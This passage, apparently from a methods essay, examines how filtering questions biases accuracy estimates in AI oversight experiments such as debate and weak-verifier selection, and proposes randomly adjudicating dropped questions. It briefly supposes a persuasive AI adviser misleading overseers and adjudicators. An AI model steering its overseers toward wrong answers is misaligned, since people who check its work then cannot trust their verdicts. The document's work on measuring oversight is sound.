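| 2 | 67% | 59% | 6% |

For Diamond, *c* = 2 implies that the overseer does somewhat better than a coin flip on the dropped questions of a two-option test, which is plausible. For the main set, the same *c* implies that the overseer gets almost all of the dropped questions wrong. An analyst should therefore always convert *c* into the accuracy it implies on the dropped questions.

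An expert-agreement filter probably pushes *c* above 1, and a non-expert-failure filter probably pushes it below 1. In the earlier invented pool of 1,000 questions, *c* is about 1.8 with the expert-agreement filter alone, 0.54 with the non-expert-failure filter alone and 0.87 with both, so values like 2 and 0.5 are not extreme.

The kept set contains no information about the value of *c*. Some Bayesian versions of Zhou's method put a probability distribution on the ratios instead of fixing them. This is a convenient way to summarize an analyst's uncertainty, but the answer then depends heavily on the distribution the analyst chose.

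### Kosinski and Barnhart's region and model

Kosinski and Barnhart published two methods for handling verification that depends on the disease. In *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003), they accept that any such adjustment involves "ultimately uncheckable assumptions". They therefore find all combinations of sensitivity and specificity that the observed data allow, which they call the test ignorance region. The analyst takes every possible pair of counts for diseased patients among the unverified positives and among the unverified negatives, and plots the sensitivity and specificity that each pair implies.

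Alonzo applies this to a stress echocardiography study, in which doctors verified only 78 of 487 patients with chest pain:

| Test result | Diseased | Not diseased | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 43 | 7 | 30 |
| Negative | 15 | 13 | 379 |

Sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83% and specificity from 26% to 98%, but the two are linked, so many pairs are impossible. The verified patients alone give a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 65%, but no assignment of diagnoses to the other 409 patients produces that pair. If sensitivity were 74%, specificity would have to be at least 91%. The Begg–Greenes estimates, a sensitivity of 24% and a specificity of 94%, are a possible pair.

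The region is less informative about accuracy, because for accuracy it is just the range between the worst-case limits already described. A score on the kept questions always falls within that range, so this method can never show that an uncorrected accuracy figure is impossible.

Their other method, in *Accounting for Nonignorable Verification Bias in Assessment of Diagnostic Tests* (2003), is meant to produce a single estimate using three logistic regressions. The first predicts who has the disease, the second predicts the test result from disease status, and the third predicts verification from both the test result and disease status. Since nobody knows the disease status of unverified patients, the method enters each of them twice, once as diseased and once as healthy, and weights each copy by its current probability. It then alternates between refitting the regressions and updating the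 weights until the results stop changing.

If the disease has no effect in the verification regression, the data are missing at random. Alonzo notes that analysts can test this statistically, while de Groot and colleagues say that nobody can test it with the data at hand. Both are right in a sense, because the test is valid if the regressions have the correct form, but the data can't fully confirm that they do.

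The 71% sensitivity estimated from the heart scan data comes from this method without covariates, and it depends heavily on the model's assumed form. The table of scan results has six counts, but only five can vary freely once the total is fixed. The model has six unknowns: the disease rate, the sensitivity, the specificity, and three numbers that describe verification. For any assumed effect of disease on verification, some setting of the other five unknowns reproduces the table exactly, so sensitivities from 49% to 97.5% fit equally well.

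The 71% probably reflects the algorithm's starting values. The published estimates imply that 1,108 of the 2,217 unverified patients (50.0%) had the disease, which is what one would expect if the algorithm initially gave each patient's two copies equal weight and the data never changed the total. The estimates would also mean that, after a positive scan, disease was much more common among unverified patients than verified ones (74% against 46%), but doctors don't usually leave the likelier cases unverified.

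Adding a covariate can supply enough counts for a unique estimate, but that estimate may be too imprecise to be useful. When Arifin and Yusof included age, the 95% interval ran from 51% to 89% for sensitivity and from 9% to 93% for negative predictive value.

*Estimation of the Volume Under the ROC Surface* (To Duc, Chiogna and Adimari, 2016) shows why the parameters have a unique solution in a related model, for tests that sort patients into three stages of disease. Two different sets of parameters could produce the same observed data only if a straight line matched a curve at every possible test value, which can happen only if the test is unrelated to the disease. The straight line comes from the model's assumption that the log-odds of disease rise in proportion to the test value. If the true relation bends, an analyst using the model may mistake the bend for evidence about how doctors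 chose patients.

*Improving estimation of the volume under the ROC surface* (To, Adimari and Chiogna, 2019) lists the drawbacks of that approach. It works only for particular forms of the regressions, analysts can't check those forms against the data, and the estimated effect of disease on verification is often badly biased even in fairly large samples. The paper proposes using an instrumental variable, here a variable that predicts the disease but has no effect on verification once the disease, the test result and the other covariates are known.

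An instrumental variable for an expert-agreement filter is hard to think of. Topic and length probably affect both experts and overseers. Randomly giving some overseers a stronger adviser doesn't work either. Overseers with a weak adviser would be right mostly on easy questions, which the filter tends to keep, while those with a strong adviser would also be right on many hard ones. So among the questions an overseer gets right, the chance of passing the filter would still depend on the adviser.

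A simpler objection also applies to using any of these regressions on disputed questions. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so the model assumes that every question has some chance of passing the filter, whereas a fixed rule always excludes disputed questions.

### Could better covariates rescue the correction?

A defender of the correction could reply that whether two particular validators agree is partly luck, so a fairly hard question will sometimes pass. If the pool's records include each question's topic and length, the experts' stated confidence and perhaps the time they took, then a question that passed may be about as hard as a dropped question with the same record, and can stand in for it. De Groot and colleagues make a similar argument for medicine, where corrections work better the more researchers record about what influences the decision to verify.

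This is a good argument, and it justifies leaving the validators' answers out of the adjustment. But it requires the covariates to capture nearly all of the difficulty that experts and overseers share. Take the earlier pool in which each expert was 85% likely to be right on the easier half and 45% likely on the harder half. Suppose the overseer would score 90% and 60% on the two halves, so full-pool accuracy is 75%. A filter that requires two experts to be right gives a kept-set score of 83.4%. The adjusted score depends on how well the covariates identify which half a question belongs to:

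| Questions the covariates place in the correct half | Adjusted score | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 83.4% | None |
| 80% | 81.1% | 28% |
| 95% | 77.2% | 74% |
| 100% | 75.0% | All |

Even covariates that place four out of five questions correctly remove little more than a quarter of the error. Topic and length alone would probably remove less. Expert confidence is more promising, provided that researchers record it for both dropped and kept questions and that experts know when they are unsure. But the adjustment can't help with questions that no expert would get right by luck, such as those with a wrong key, because the kept set contains almost nothing like them.

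### Do ambiguous questions belong in the target?

Accuracy doesn't matter on ambiguous questions that have no right answer, and full-pool accuracy already leaves these out. Removing them also narrows the worst-case limits. If half of the 348 questions outside Diamond had no answer, an overseer with 80% on Diamond would have a full-pool accuracy between 43% and 89%, instead of 29% and 93%.

An expert-agreement filter doesn't distinguish questions without an answer from hard questions that one expert got wrong. Experts who validate hard scientific questions often make mistakes, so many of the disputed questions probably have an answer. A researcher who excludes all of them changes the target from "questions with an answer" to "questions on which these experts agreed".

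QuALITY's procedure offers a better way to decide which questions belong in the target, because untimed validators answered each question and separately rated whether it was answerable. A question belongs if most of them call it clear but they split over the answer, and it doesn't if most call it ambiguous. These ratings are also opinions, and a validator who has misunderstood a question may think it clear. But the ratings measure ambiguity directly, which disagreement alone does not.

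People who oversee real AI systems will still face ambiguous cases, and accuracy is the wrong measure for those. If the evidence doesn't favor either of two answers, a good overseer should report about 50% confidence in each, and a protocol that leaves people 90% confident has done harm whichever answer they chose. Researchers could measure this overconfidence on disputed questions without deciding which answer is correct, although they would still have to show that the evidence was balanced.

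All of these methods start from a collected pool of questions, and even the worst-case limits require knowing how many questions the filter dropped. Nobody can count the tasks that writers never turned into questions because the answers were too uncertain, the work would have taken months, or no one thought of them. Without that count, it is impossible to calculate a correction or a limit for those tasks.

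## AI evaluations that compared kept and removed items

Most AI evaluations publish the questions that passed a filter but little information about the rest. Three from 2026, covering judgments of blame, questions about long videos, and forecasting, provide more. None is an oversight experiment, and none applies Begg–Greenes or its successors. The video study comes closest to oversight because a weak model chooses among a stronger model's answers. Its tables are also detailed enough to show how much a filter changed the score.

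### Experts who disagreed about blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models judge responsibility and blame as people do. Each question describes an event that ended badly and asks how much one person should be held responsible or blamed. The possible answers are high, medium, low and no. Some scenarios are vignettes based on psychological research, and the others retell posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

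Two social psychologists independently answered all 8,800 questions. The researchers kept the 7,639 questions on which the two agreed and tested 32 models on them. This expert-agreement filter didn't use a question writer's answers, so the experts' shared answers are the answer key. It removed 10.6% of the vignette questions and 17.2% of the Reddit ones.

Yu and colleagues then compared the questions before and after filtering. Vignettes rose from 60.7% to 62.5% of the questions. Among the vignettes, the shares of three kinds of relationship between the characters changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. The shares with each of five features the researchers had labelled, such as whether the person acted intentionally, changed by at most 2.4 points. They conclude that the broad composition stayed similar, although the frequencies of the answers changed.

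The changes look larger as removal rates. These are the vignette questions about blame, with the first "medium" count obtained by subtraction:

| Experts' answer | Before filtering | After filtering | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 583 | 556 | 5% |
| Medium | 733 | 550 | 25% |
| Low | 744 | 639 | 14% |
| No | 612 | 592 | 3% |

The filter removed about a quarter of the "medium" questions and hardly any of the "no" questions, so the data are missing not at random. This pattern makes sense because a middle answer has a neighbor on either side, and two careful people can easily end up one step apart. The removal rates are approximate because the first column counts one answer per question, even where the experts gave two.

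Disagreement was also concentrated in the vignettes about laboratory accidents. The published counts imply that these vignettes lost 379 of their 1,024 questions (37%), while all the others lost 189 of 4,320 (4%). The comparison by relationship does not show this because laboratory accidents appear in two of the three relationship categories, mixed with other stories. The researchers made many versions of each story from a template, so the experts may have disagreed about something in the laboratory templates and repeated that disagreement across versions. If so, the 379 removed questions reflect only a few separate disagreements.

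A composition check can also miss differences in difficulty. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the kept vignette questions about blame where the answer is "high" or "no", and on 45% of those where it is "medium" or "low", for a kept-set score of 57.3%. If it did equally well on the removed questions with the same answers, it would score 56.2% on the full pool, so the change in mix adds only 1.1 points. But the removed questions are probably harder than kept questions with the same answer. If adjudication settled them all and the model was right on 30%, its full-pool accuracy would be 53.9%. The kept-set score would then be 3.4 points too high, and the change in mix would account for less than a third of that error. Yu and colleagues warn that such checks "do not recover the excluded judgment disagreements".

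Their data could help with overlap, though. The experts judged the English and Chinese versions of each question separately, and 35 more questions passed in English than in Chinese. So at least 35 questions passed in English but failed in Chinese, either by chance or because the translation changed something. If this happened often, the kept set contains the other-language versions of many disputed questions.

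### A filter on the form of the answer

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studies a common way of getting better answers from AI. One model answers a multiple-choice question about a long video eight times, then a second model, the verifier, watches the video again and picks one of those answers. The verifier acts as the overseer. The weakest verifier in the study was Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model. On Video-Holmes, a benchmark of reasoning questions, its picks scored about 7 points lower than the most common of the eight answers.

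Phi-3.5-Vision sometimes replied in the requested form, "Answer: X", and sometimes with only a letter, which is also a complete answer. An analyst who accepted only the requested form would drop between 22% and 63% of the responses, depending on the benchmark and the number of video frames the model received.

The responses that gave only a letter were skewed toward option A. On MLVU-Test, another video benchmark, these responses were A about 28 to 32 percentage points more often than the correct answer was. Responses in the requested form showed no significant skew toward A on any benchmark. The correct answer was A about equally often in both groups, so the dropped questions did not have an unusual answer key. An analyst who looked only at the kept responses would have missed the bias.

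This is much closer to the medical case than an expert-agreement filter is. The overseer judges every question first, and the filter then acts on something about the verdict. The answer key also covers every question, so the published figures give both the kept-set accuracy and the accuracy on everything:

| Benchmark and frames | Dropped | Accuracy on kept | Accuracy on dropped | Accuracy on all | Error in kept-set score |
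|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLVU-Test, 24 | 39% | 71.5% | 54.8% | 64.9% | +6.6 |
| MLVU-Test, 48 | 45% | 70.2% | 56.8% | 64.1% | +6.1 |
| MLVU-Test, 64 | 35% | 69.3% | 54.0% | 63.9% | +5.4 |
| Video-Holmes, 24 | 32% | 53.8% | 47.0% | 51.6% | +2.2 |
| Video-Holmes, 48 | 33% | 53.4% | 41.7% | 49.5% | +3.9 |
| Video-Holmes, 64 | 22% | 52.3% | 38.6% | 49.3% | +3.0 |
| EgoSchema, 16 | 63% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.8% | −0.1 |
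| EgoSchema, 48 | 54% | 67.7% | 63.4% | 65.4% | +2.3 |

The filter that dropped the most responses did the least damage, because the verifier was equally accurate on both groups.

An error of this size can change a conclusion. On MLVU-Test with 24 frames, the most common answer was right 72.9% of the time. The verifier was 8 points behind, but its kept-set score of 71.5% makes it look almost as good. Scoring both methods on the kept questions only partly corrects this, since the verifier then trails by 5.5 points.

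The Begg–Greenes correction would probably not have fixed the score. Its natural version treats the chosen letter as the test result and assumes that a pick of A is equally reliable whether or not the filter kept it. On EgoSchema with 48 frames, A was correct for about 20% of the questions, but about 34% of the bare-letter responses were A. At most about 59% of those A responses can have been right, whereas responses in the requested form were 67.7% accurate overall. The correction would therefore probably overestimate the accuracy of the dropped responses.

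Adjusting for difficulty would not have helped much either. The study measured difficulty by how often the most common of the eight answers was right. On Video-Holmes and EgoSchema, the kept and dropped questions did not differ significantly by this measure, yet on Video-Holmes the verifier was 7 to 14 points less accurate on the dropped ones. A stronger verifier showed almost no excess of A answers on the MLVU-Test questions that Phi-3.5-Vision had answered with only a letter. The problem was therefore mostly how Phi-3.5-Vision responded, which no covariate describing only the questions can capture.

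The form of the response does capture it, but the filter drops every response that is only a letter, so overlap fails, as it does with expert agreement. The solution here is to score those responses as well.

The researchers accidentally filtered some responses at first by limiting them to 1,024 tokens (small units of text), which cut off some of the longer ones. Under that limit, the stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B, appeared to favor answer A by 5.8 points on MLVU-Test and 2.2 on Video-Holmes. With a much higher limit and a better way of extracting its answers, it picked A slightly less often than A was correct. The token limit had created a false bias, unlike the format filter, which would have hidden a real one.

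When very few verdicts are missing, worst-case bounds are enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest verifier on Video-Holmes, gave no usable verdict on 3 of the 1,837 questions. Counting those as wrong reduced its lead over the most common answer only from 3.1 points to 3.0.

The evidence about bare letters comes from one weak model, and other overseers may behave differently. But researchers also drop responses from experiments with people because of how they were given, as Carro and colleagues did with suspiciously fast ones. A bare letter may be the model's equivalent of a hurried answer, which real overseers will sometimes give.

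### Keeping the cases where help helped

*Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues, 2026) studies models that forecast a series of numbers, such as hourly electricity use, from its past values and a written scenario. An AI model wrote each scenario after seeing what the series did next. For the test set, the researchers had GPT-5.2 forecast each case with and without the scenario, and kept only the 904 cases where the scenario improved the forecast.

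The equivalent in an oversight experiment would be to keep only the questions on which advice improved a reference overseer's verdicts, and then measure how much advice helps. This selection would largely determine the result for the reference overseer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.2's strong results on the kept cases may partly reflect its role in choosing them.

Zheng and colleagues also tested other language models on both the kept and the rejected cases. Among cases that were hard to forecast from past values alone, scenarios helped every language model on the kept cases but made forecasts worse on the rejected ones. Scenarios swapped in from other cases did not help. So luck in GPT-5.2's forecasts does not fully explain which cases the filter kept, although they also found that a different filtering model would have accepted a somewhat different set.

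Zheng and colleagues argue that the filter is necessary because useless scenarios could make it look as if a model can't use context at all. That is a good reason to filter when testing whether a model can use helpful context, but measuring how much context helps on average requires the rejected cases too. Suppose scenarios reduce errors by 20% on the 60% of cases that pass the filter and increase them by 15% on the rest. If the forecasts without scenarios are equally accurate in both groups, the average reduction is only 6%. Zheng and colleagues say that their results do not estimate the gains to expect in real use.

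This kind of filter would be especially misleading in an oversight experiment, because it would remove the questions on which a persuasive adviser convinced the overseer of a wrong answer.

They also compared filtered and unfiltered training data in equal-sized samples, ranging from 5,000 to 50,000 cases. Models trained on filtered data had about 2% to 4% lower validation loss, a measure of prediction error. They call this result suggestive, partly because they used a cheaper model as the filter.

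Comparing training sets of equal size prevents the filtered data from looking worse merely because there is less of it. However, the cases used to measure the loss had passed the same kind of filter, so they were more like the filtered training data. Models trained on that data might have no advantage on unfiltered cases. A small average difference can also hide a large gain on some cases and a large loss on others.

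### How filters change the share of wrong keys

Filtering also changes how many of the answer keys are wrong. It makes wrong keys more common if wrongly keyed questions pass more often than soundly keyed ones, and less common if they pass less often. In terms of odds:

odds of a wrong key in the kept set = odds in the pool × (pass rate with a wrong key ÷ pass rate with a sound key)

Suppose 10% of the keys in a pool are wrong. The non-expert-failure filter from the earlier example keeps a question if at most one of three non-experts matches the key. When the key is correct, each non-expert matches it 34% of the time, and 73% of the questions pass. When the key is wrong, each matches it less often, say 14% of the time, and about 95% of the questions pass. The share of wrong keys rises from 10% to 12.6% because a non-expert who gives the right answer to a wrongly keyed question counts as having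 failed.

Now add two experts who must both match the key. Each does so 65% of the time if the key is sound and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If they err independently, both will match a sound key 42% of the time and a wrong one only 1% of the time, which almost eliminates wrong keys. But experts often learned from the same textbooks as the question's writer. If that leads both to match a wrong key half the time, the filters leave a larger share of wrong keys than they started with:

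| Filters | Soundly keyed questions that pass | Wrongly keyed questions that pass | Wrong keys in the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Non-expert failure | 73% | 95% | 12.6% |
| Non-expert failure and two independent experts | 31% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Non-expert failure and two experts who share the writer's mistakes | 31% | 48% | 14.6% |

With these numbers, the two filters together reduce the share of wrong keys only if both experts match a wrong key less than about 32% of the time. The experts' agreement rate doesn't show how often this happens, because it includes both shared mistakes and shared correct answers. In Michael and colleagues' study, debaters disputed about 13% of the answers that validators had unanimously accepted, so shared mistakes, or at least shared readings of an ambiguous question, seem fairly common.

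Scoring an overseer against the writer's key on questions that experts dispute would still give some information. If the experts are independent and their agreement is the only filter, it drops 62% of the pool, but the writer's key is correct for 84% of the dropped questions. However, the score would not be directly comparable with the score on the kept questions, because 16% of the dropped questions would have a wrong key, compared with 0.3% of the kept ones.

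### Audits of filtered sets

Humanity's Last Exam strictly screened out questions that AI models could answer, but its check on the answers was fairly light. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, with a share of $500,000 in prizes as an incentive. They first tested each question on leading AI models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses.

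More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these questions, and after a second round of review the public set had 2,500. The organizers did not expect reviewers to fully verify every solution, because many questions were too specialized.

A filter this strict can greatly increase the share of questions with wrong keys. About 19% of attempts passed. If 3% of attempts had a wrong key, and 95% of those passed because the models didn't give the writer's wrong answer, about 15% of the questions that passed would have wrong keys. This is only an illustration, because writers could make several attempts at one question and later reviews changed the mix of questions.

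The organizers checked some questions more thoroughly. Before release, they twice had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions. They fixed or removed problem questions after the first audit, and after the second they estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public set's answers. After release, they paid readers to report errors.

Experts can disagree with an answer that is correct. In a later review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers after several reviewers had considered them, and with 25% if one dissenting expert was enough. So more than a quarter of the questions that a unanimity rule would have removed passed a fuller review. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI give the example of a reviewer who knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer. They have an interest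 in defending their benchmark, but their explanation is plausible and gives another reason to expect that an expert-agreement filter discards many sound questions.

They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a web search, removed those that were easy to look up, and found that model scores were similar before and after. This is reassuring about the scores but is weak evidence about the removed questions, because removing a few questions barely changes a score, however well or badly models did on them.

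GPQA Diamond had a stricter expert check, and its errors are much rarer. If 3.5% of its questions are flawed, as *FindTheFlaws* suggests, and 26% of those in the extended set are, then a flawed question was about a tenth as likely as a sound one to enter Diamond. In the example with two independent experts, it was about a thirtieth as likely. GPQA's experts therefore probably caught most of the wrong answer keys but shared some of the writers' mistakes, although both error rates are too uncertain to confirm this.

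In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate among the other 362 is probably much lower than 59.4%, because models usually solved those problems, and a test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail.

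The audit is itself a partial verification, because OpenAI chose which problems to check based on the models' results. Such an audit is good at finding tests that are too strict but likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because a wrong solution that passes counts as a success. Similarly, an auditor who checks only the questions that an overseer got "wrong" will find keys that mark correct verdicts as wrong, but never keys that mark a verdict as correct because the overseer made the same mistake as the writer.

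## Collecting data that make a correction possible

Researchers who are still building a question set can avoid most of these problems by checking a random sample of the dropped questions. Medical researchers have done the equivalent with patients. Gravitt, Paul and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, compared three screening tests for cervical cancer in India and assigned a random 20% of the women to colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, whatever their test results. In ATHENA, an American study of more than 47,000 women, doctors referred to colposcopy a random subset of the women who had tested negative on both screening tests (Stoler, Baker and colleagues, 2019, *Approaches to triage optimization in HPV primary screening*).

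Cronin and Vickers also suggest this design, but warn that it would put healthy people through unnecessary and possibly harmful procedures. Re-examining a question harms nobody, so oversight researchers have less reason to avoid the design.

### The design

1. Run the protocol on every candidate question. This supplies the overseer's verdicts on the questions that the filter drops.
2. Record every validator's answer, confidence and objections. The analyst then knows why the filter dropped each question and can see how a looser filter would have changed the results.
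3. Draw a random sample of the dropped items and have a panel adjudicate them, meaning that it determines the right answer more thoroughly than the validators did. Sampling restores overlap, because every dropped question now has a known chance of being checked. Adjudication supplies the definite answers, or establishes that a question has none.
4. Use fresh validators for the reported baselines. This removes selection on noise.
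5. Publish the dropped items with the reason for each, so that other researchers can extend the audit or apply a different filter.

The basic estimate requires verdicts only on the kept questions and the adjudicated ones. If human overseers make it too expensive to run the protocol on every question, researchers can draw the adjudication sample first and hold debates only on the sampled and kept questions. With AI overseers, the extra verdicts cost little and can help researchers decide which questions to adjudicate.

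Fresh validators are needed mainly for the kept set. The original validators' average over the whole unfiltered pool is not affected by selection on noise, although it still depends on the answer key. An expert whose answers the filter ignores also counts as fresh, so if two experts decide which questions pass, a third can provide the baseline. Adjudicators can't provide it because their own answers become the key.

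The panel has to report a result for every question in the sample. In the random group that Gravitt and colleagues examined, 61 of the 114 women who needed a biopsy refused it. The researchers had to assume that they had the same disease rate as women with the same test results who accepted, which is the kind of assumption that random selection was meant to avoid. A panel that swaps its hardest questions for easier ones would create the same problem.

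### A worked example

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 candidate questions, and an expert-agreement filter keeps 400. The overseer is right on 320 of those, or 80%. A panel then adjudicates a random sample of 100 of the 600 dropped questions and finds that 20 have no definite answer. The overseer is right on 44 of the other 80, or 55%.

If 80% of the sample is answerable, then about 480 of the 600 dropped questions are, and the overseer would be right on about 264 of them:

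full-pool accuracy = (320 + 264) ÷ (400 + 480) = 584 ÷ 880 = 66.4%

The kept-set score was therefore almost 14 points too high. The 95% interval around the new estimate is about 60% to 73%, and nearly all of its width comes from the dropped questions:

| | Accuracy | Standard error | Share of the answerable pool | Contribution to the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 80% | 2.0 points | 45% | 0.9 points |
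| Dropped | 55% | 5.6 points | 55% | 3.0 points |

The two contributions combine to 3.2 points (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction. This calculation treats the number of answerable questions, 480, as known. The true number could easily be 50 higher or lower, but the estimate would barely change, to 65.8% with 530 or 67.0% with 430.

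An interval of 60% to 73% describes the overseer's accuracy on similar questions in general. If the researchers care only about these 1,000, the kept questions contribute no uncertainty, and the panel has already examined a sixth of the dropped ones. The interval narrows slightly, to 61–72%. A larger audit helps more, assuming that the same percentages hold:

| Dropped questions adjudicated | Margin for these 1,000 questions | Margin for similar questions |
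|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 200 | ±3.4 points | ±4.6 points |
| 300 | ±2.4 points | ±3.9 points |
| All 600 | None | ±3.0 points |

This holds only if the sample is random. If the researchers had picked the 100 questions by hand, they would know nothing about the other 500, and full-pool accuracy could be anywhere from 37% to 88%. That range is only a little narrower than the 32% to 92% they would have with no audit.

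How many adjudications a set needs depends mostly on how much of it the filter dropped. The part of the margin that comes from the dropped questions is roughly

1.96 × share dropped × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is accuracy on the dropped questions and *n* is the number of answerable ones in the sample. For QuALITY's own filter, which removed 12% of the questions, 50 answerable questions would give a margin of no more than 1.7 points. GPQA Diamond leaves out 64% of the extended set, so even 100 could leave a margin of about 6 points.

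In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of estimate on AI models. They grouped a model's answers to thousands of exam questions by its stated confidence, drew a random sample from each group, and weighted the groups by size. GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.54%, and the estimates from 5,000 simulated audits had almost no bias. The audits used the benchmark's answer key, so the result supports the sampling arithmetic but doesn't show whether a panel can settle questions that experts dispute.

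### When to sample some groups more heavily

Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. The first phase collects cheap information about every case, here the validators' answers and perhaps the overseer's confidence. The second phase collects expensive information about a sample from each group. *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) describes the standard rule, Neyman allocation, which minimizes the variance of an estimated total. It makes each group's sample proportional to

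number of questions in the group × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

with *p* now the overseer's accuracy in that group. The second factor is largest when *p* is 50%, because each result is then hardest to predict. If some questions cost more to adjudicate, the rule also divides by the square root of the cost.

Suppose a filter dropped 300 answerable questions because experts disagreed and another 300 because non-experts got them right, and the overseer scores 55% on the first group and 95% on the second. Neyman allocation splits 100 adjudications about 70 to 30. Compared with an even split, this reduces the standard error of the overseer's accuracy on all 600 questions from 3.8 points to only 3.6. If a disputed question costs four times as much to adjudicate, the best split is about 53 to 47. The questions that non-experts solved usually have a sound answer key already, so researchers can use the panel for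 a few spot checks on those and save the rest of its time for the disputed ones.

The gain was also small in Choi and colleagues' simulations. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when every confidence group got the same number, 2.46 when the numbers were proportional to group size, and 2.41 with ideal Neyman allocation. Equal numbers did badly because they put too many labels in small groups. A simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence reduced the error about as much as adding roughly a quarter more labels would have. Sorting helped even though the models' confidence was often badly calibrated, because confidence was used only to group the answers.

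Neyman allocation also requires knowing each group's accuracy, which nobody knows in advance. Choi and colleagues' version first checks 10 answers from each group and uses the results to allocate the remaining checks. The analyst then counts these first answers as known and uses the second sample to estimate only the rest of the group, because pooling the two samples can introduce bias. But *Two-phase analysis and study design for survival models with error-prone exposures* (2020), which tried a similar approach on medical data, found that a sample of 200 was too small to benefit from it.

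For an audit of 100 to 300 questions, sampling in proportion to group size is a sensible default. The main reason to oversample a small group, such as questions on which neither expert matched the key, is to get a separate figure for it. The analyst then has to weight each adjudicated question by the inverse of its group's sampling rate.

### Objections to adjudication

Adjudication is expensive, but so is the validation researchers already pay for. If three specialists spend an hour on each of 100 questions, the audit takes 300 hours. Validating 1,000 candidates takes 1,500 hours if three non-experts spend half an hour on each, which is roughly how GPQA validated its questions. However, specialists charge more per hour, and some questions would take them days or an experiment to settle.

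Using an AI model as the adjudicator often saves little or no human labeling. People still have to measure how often the model accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and the correction divides by the difference between those two rates. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Dividing by that difference, 0.44, more than doubles the sampling error. Choi and colleagues paired each of eight models with the other seven as judges. Only 6 of the 56 pairs on a text benchmark would have needed fewer human labels than having people check the answers directly, and none would have on MMMU-Pro.

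A panel may also repeat the first experts' mistake. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing adjudicators with different training, giving them more time and sources than the validators had, and collecting their answers before they talk to each other. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence for the last point. When groups of people voted after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 43% to 63%, while discussion after a debate added nothing. Requiring panels made of copies of one AI model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. However, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models. The researchers had instructed these models to hold particular beliefs, so the effect sizes may not carry over to human specialists.

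Independent votes don't correct an error that all the panelists learned from the same textbook. In the worked example, suppose the panel chose the wrong answer on 48 of the 480 answerable dropped questions. If the overseer made the same mistake each time, true full-pool accuracy would be 60.9% instead of 66.4%. If the overseer was right each time, it would be 71.8%. Adjudicating more questions would not narrow that range. The panel should also examine some kept questions, mixed in with the dropped ones and not labeled as kept, because the first experts may have agreed on wrong answers there.

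Panels can also mistake a hard question for one with no answer. If half of the 20 questions the panel set aside had answers and the overseer missed them all, the estimate would fall to about 62%. The panel should therefore use separate labels for "no definite answer" and "we could not settle this". Each unsettled question represents six dropped ones, so ten of them would leave a range of about 6 points in the estimate. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI tools for reading chest X-rays, cites a similar case, a survey in Lesotho in which estimated tuberculosis prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72% depending on how researchers treated people without a confirmed diagnosis.

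Adjudicators who read the AI's arguments may be swayed by them. This is worse than ordinary error, because an argument that misleads both the overseer and the adjudicators counts as a success for the protocol. The simplest remedy is to withhold the debate transcripts, the overseer's verdict and the validators' answers from them. In the German study *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening*, the expert reviewers likewise did not know the earlier findings when they looked at images of the cervix.

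However, the AI may have found evidence that the panel would miss, which becomes more likely as AI systems overtake specialists. A panel could record its answer, read arguments for both sides, and answer again. The researchers could then report the estimate under both answer keys. Arguments from only one side are a poor choice because, in Carro and colleagues' experiments, a single AI advocate did not make people more accurate, and it lowered the accuracy of one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, from 84% to 77%. If the two keys give very different estimates, the researchers will know that the result depends on whom the arguments persuaded, but not which key is better.

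### What existing sets can still support

Researchers could still audit some existing sets. The questions that GPQA Diamond leaves out are public, so a new panel could adjudicate a random sample of them, and researchers could run their protocols on the same sample. Auditing the 883 questions removed from QuALITY at the start would require its creators to release them.

If no audit is possible, researchers can report how many questions each rule removed and give the worst-case limits for full-pool accuracy. They can also add a sensitivity analysis, which is easiest to read as a break-even point. For example, if the researchers in the worked example had no audit and all 600 dropped questions were answerable, the overseer would have to be right on at least 63% of them for full-pool accuracy to reach 70%.

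If even the number of dropped questions is unknown, authors have to limit their claim to the kept questions, and they should describe the filter. For example, Khan and colleagues' main result is that debate raised human accuracy from 60% to 88% on questions about science-fiction stories that every untimed validator had answered correctly and most timed validators had missed. Authors should also say whether the expert and non-expert baselines come from the people whose answers were used to select the questions. If they do, the share of the gap between the baselines that was recovered is unreliable, and the gain over unaided overseers is safer to report if those overseers were not validators.
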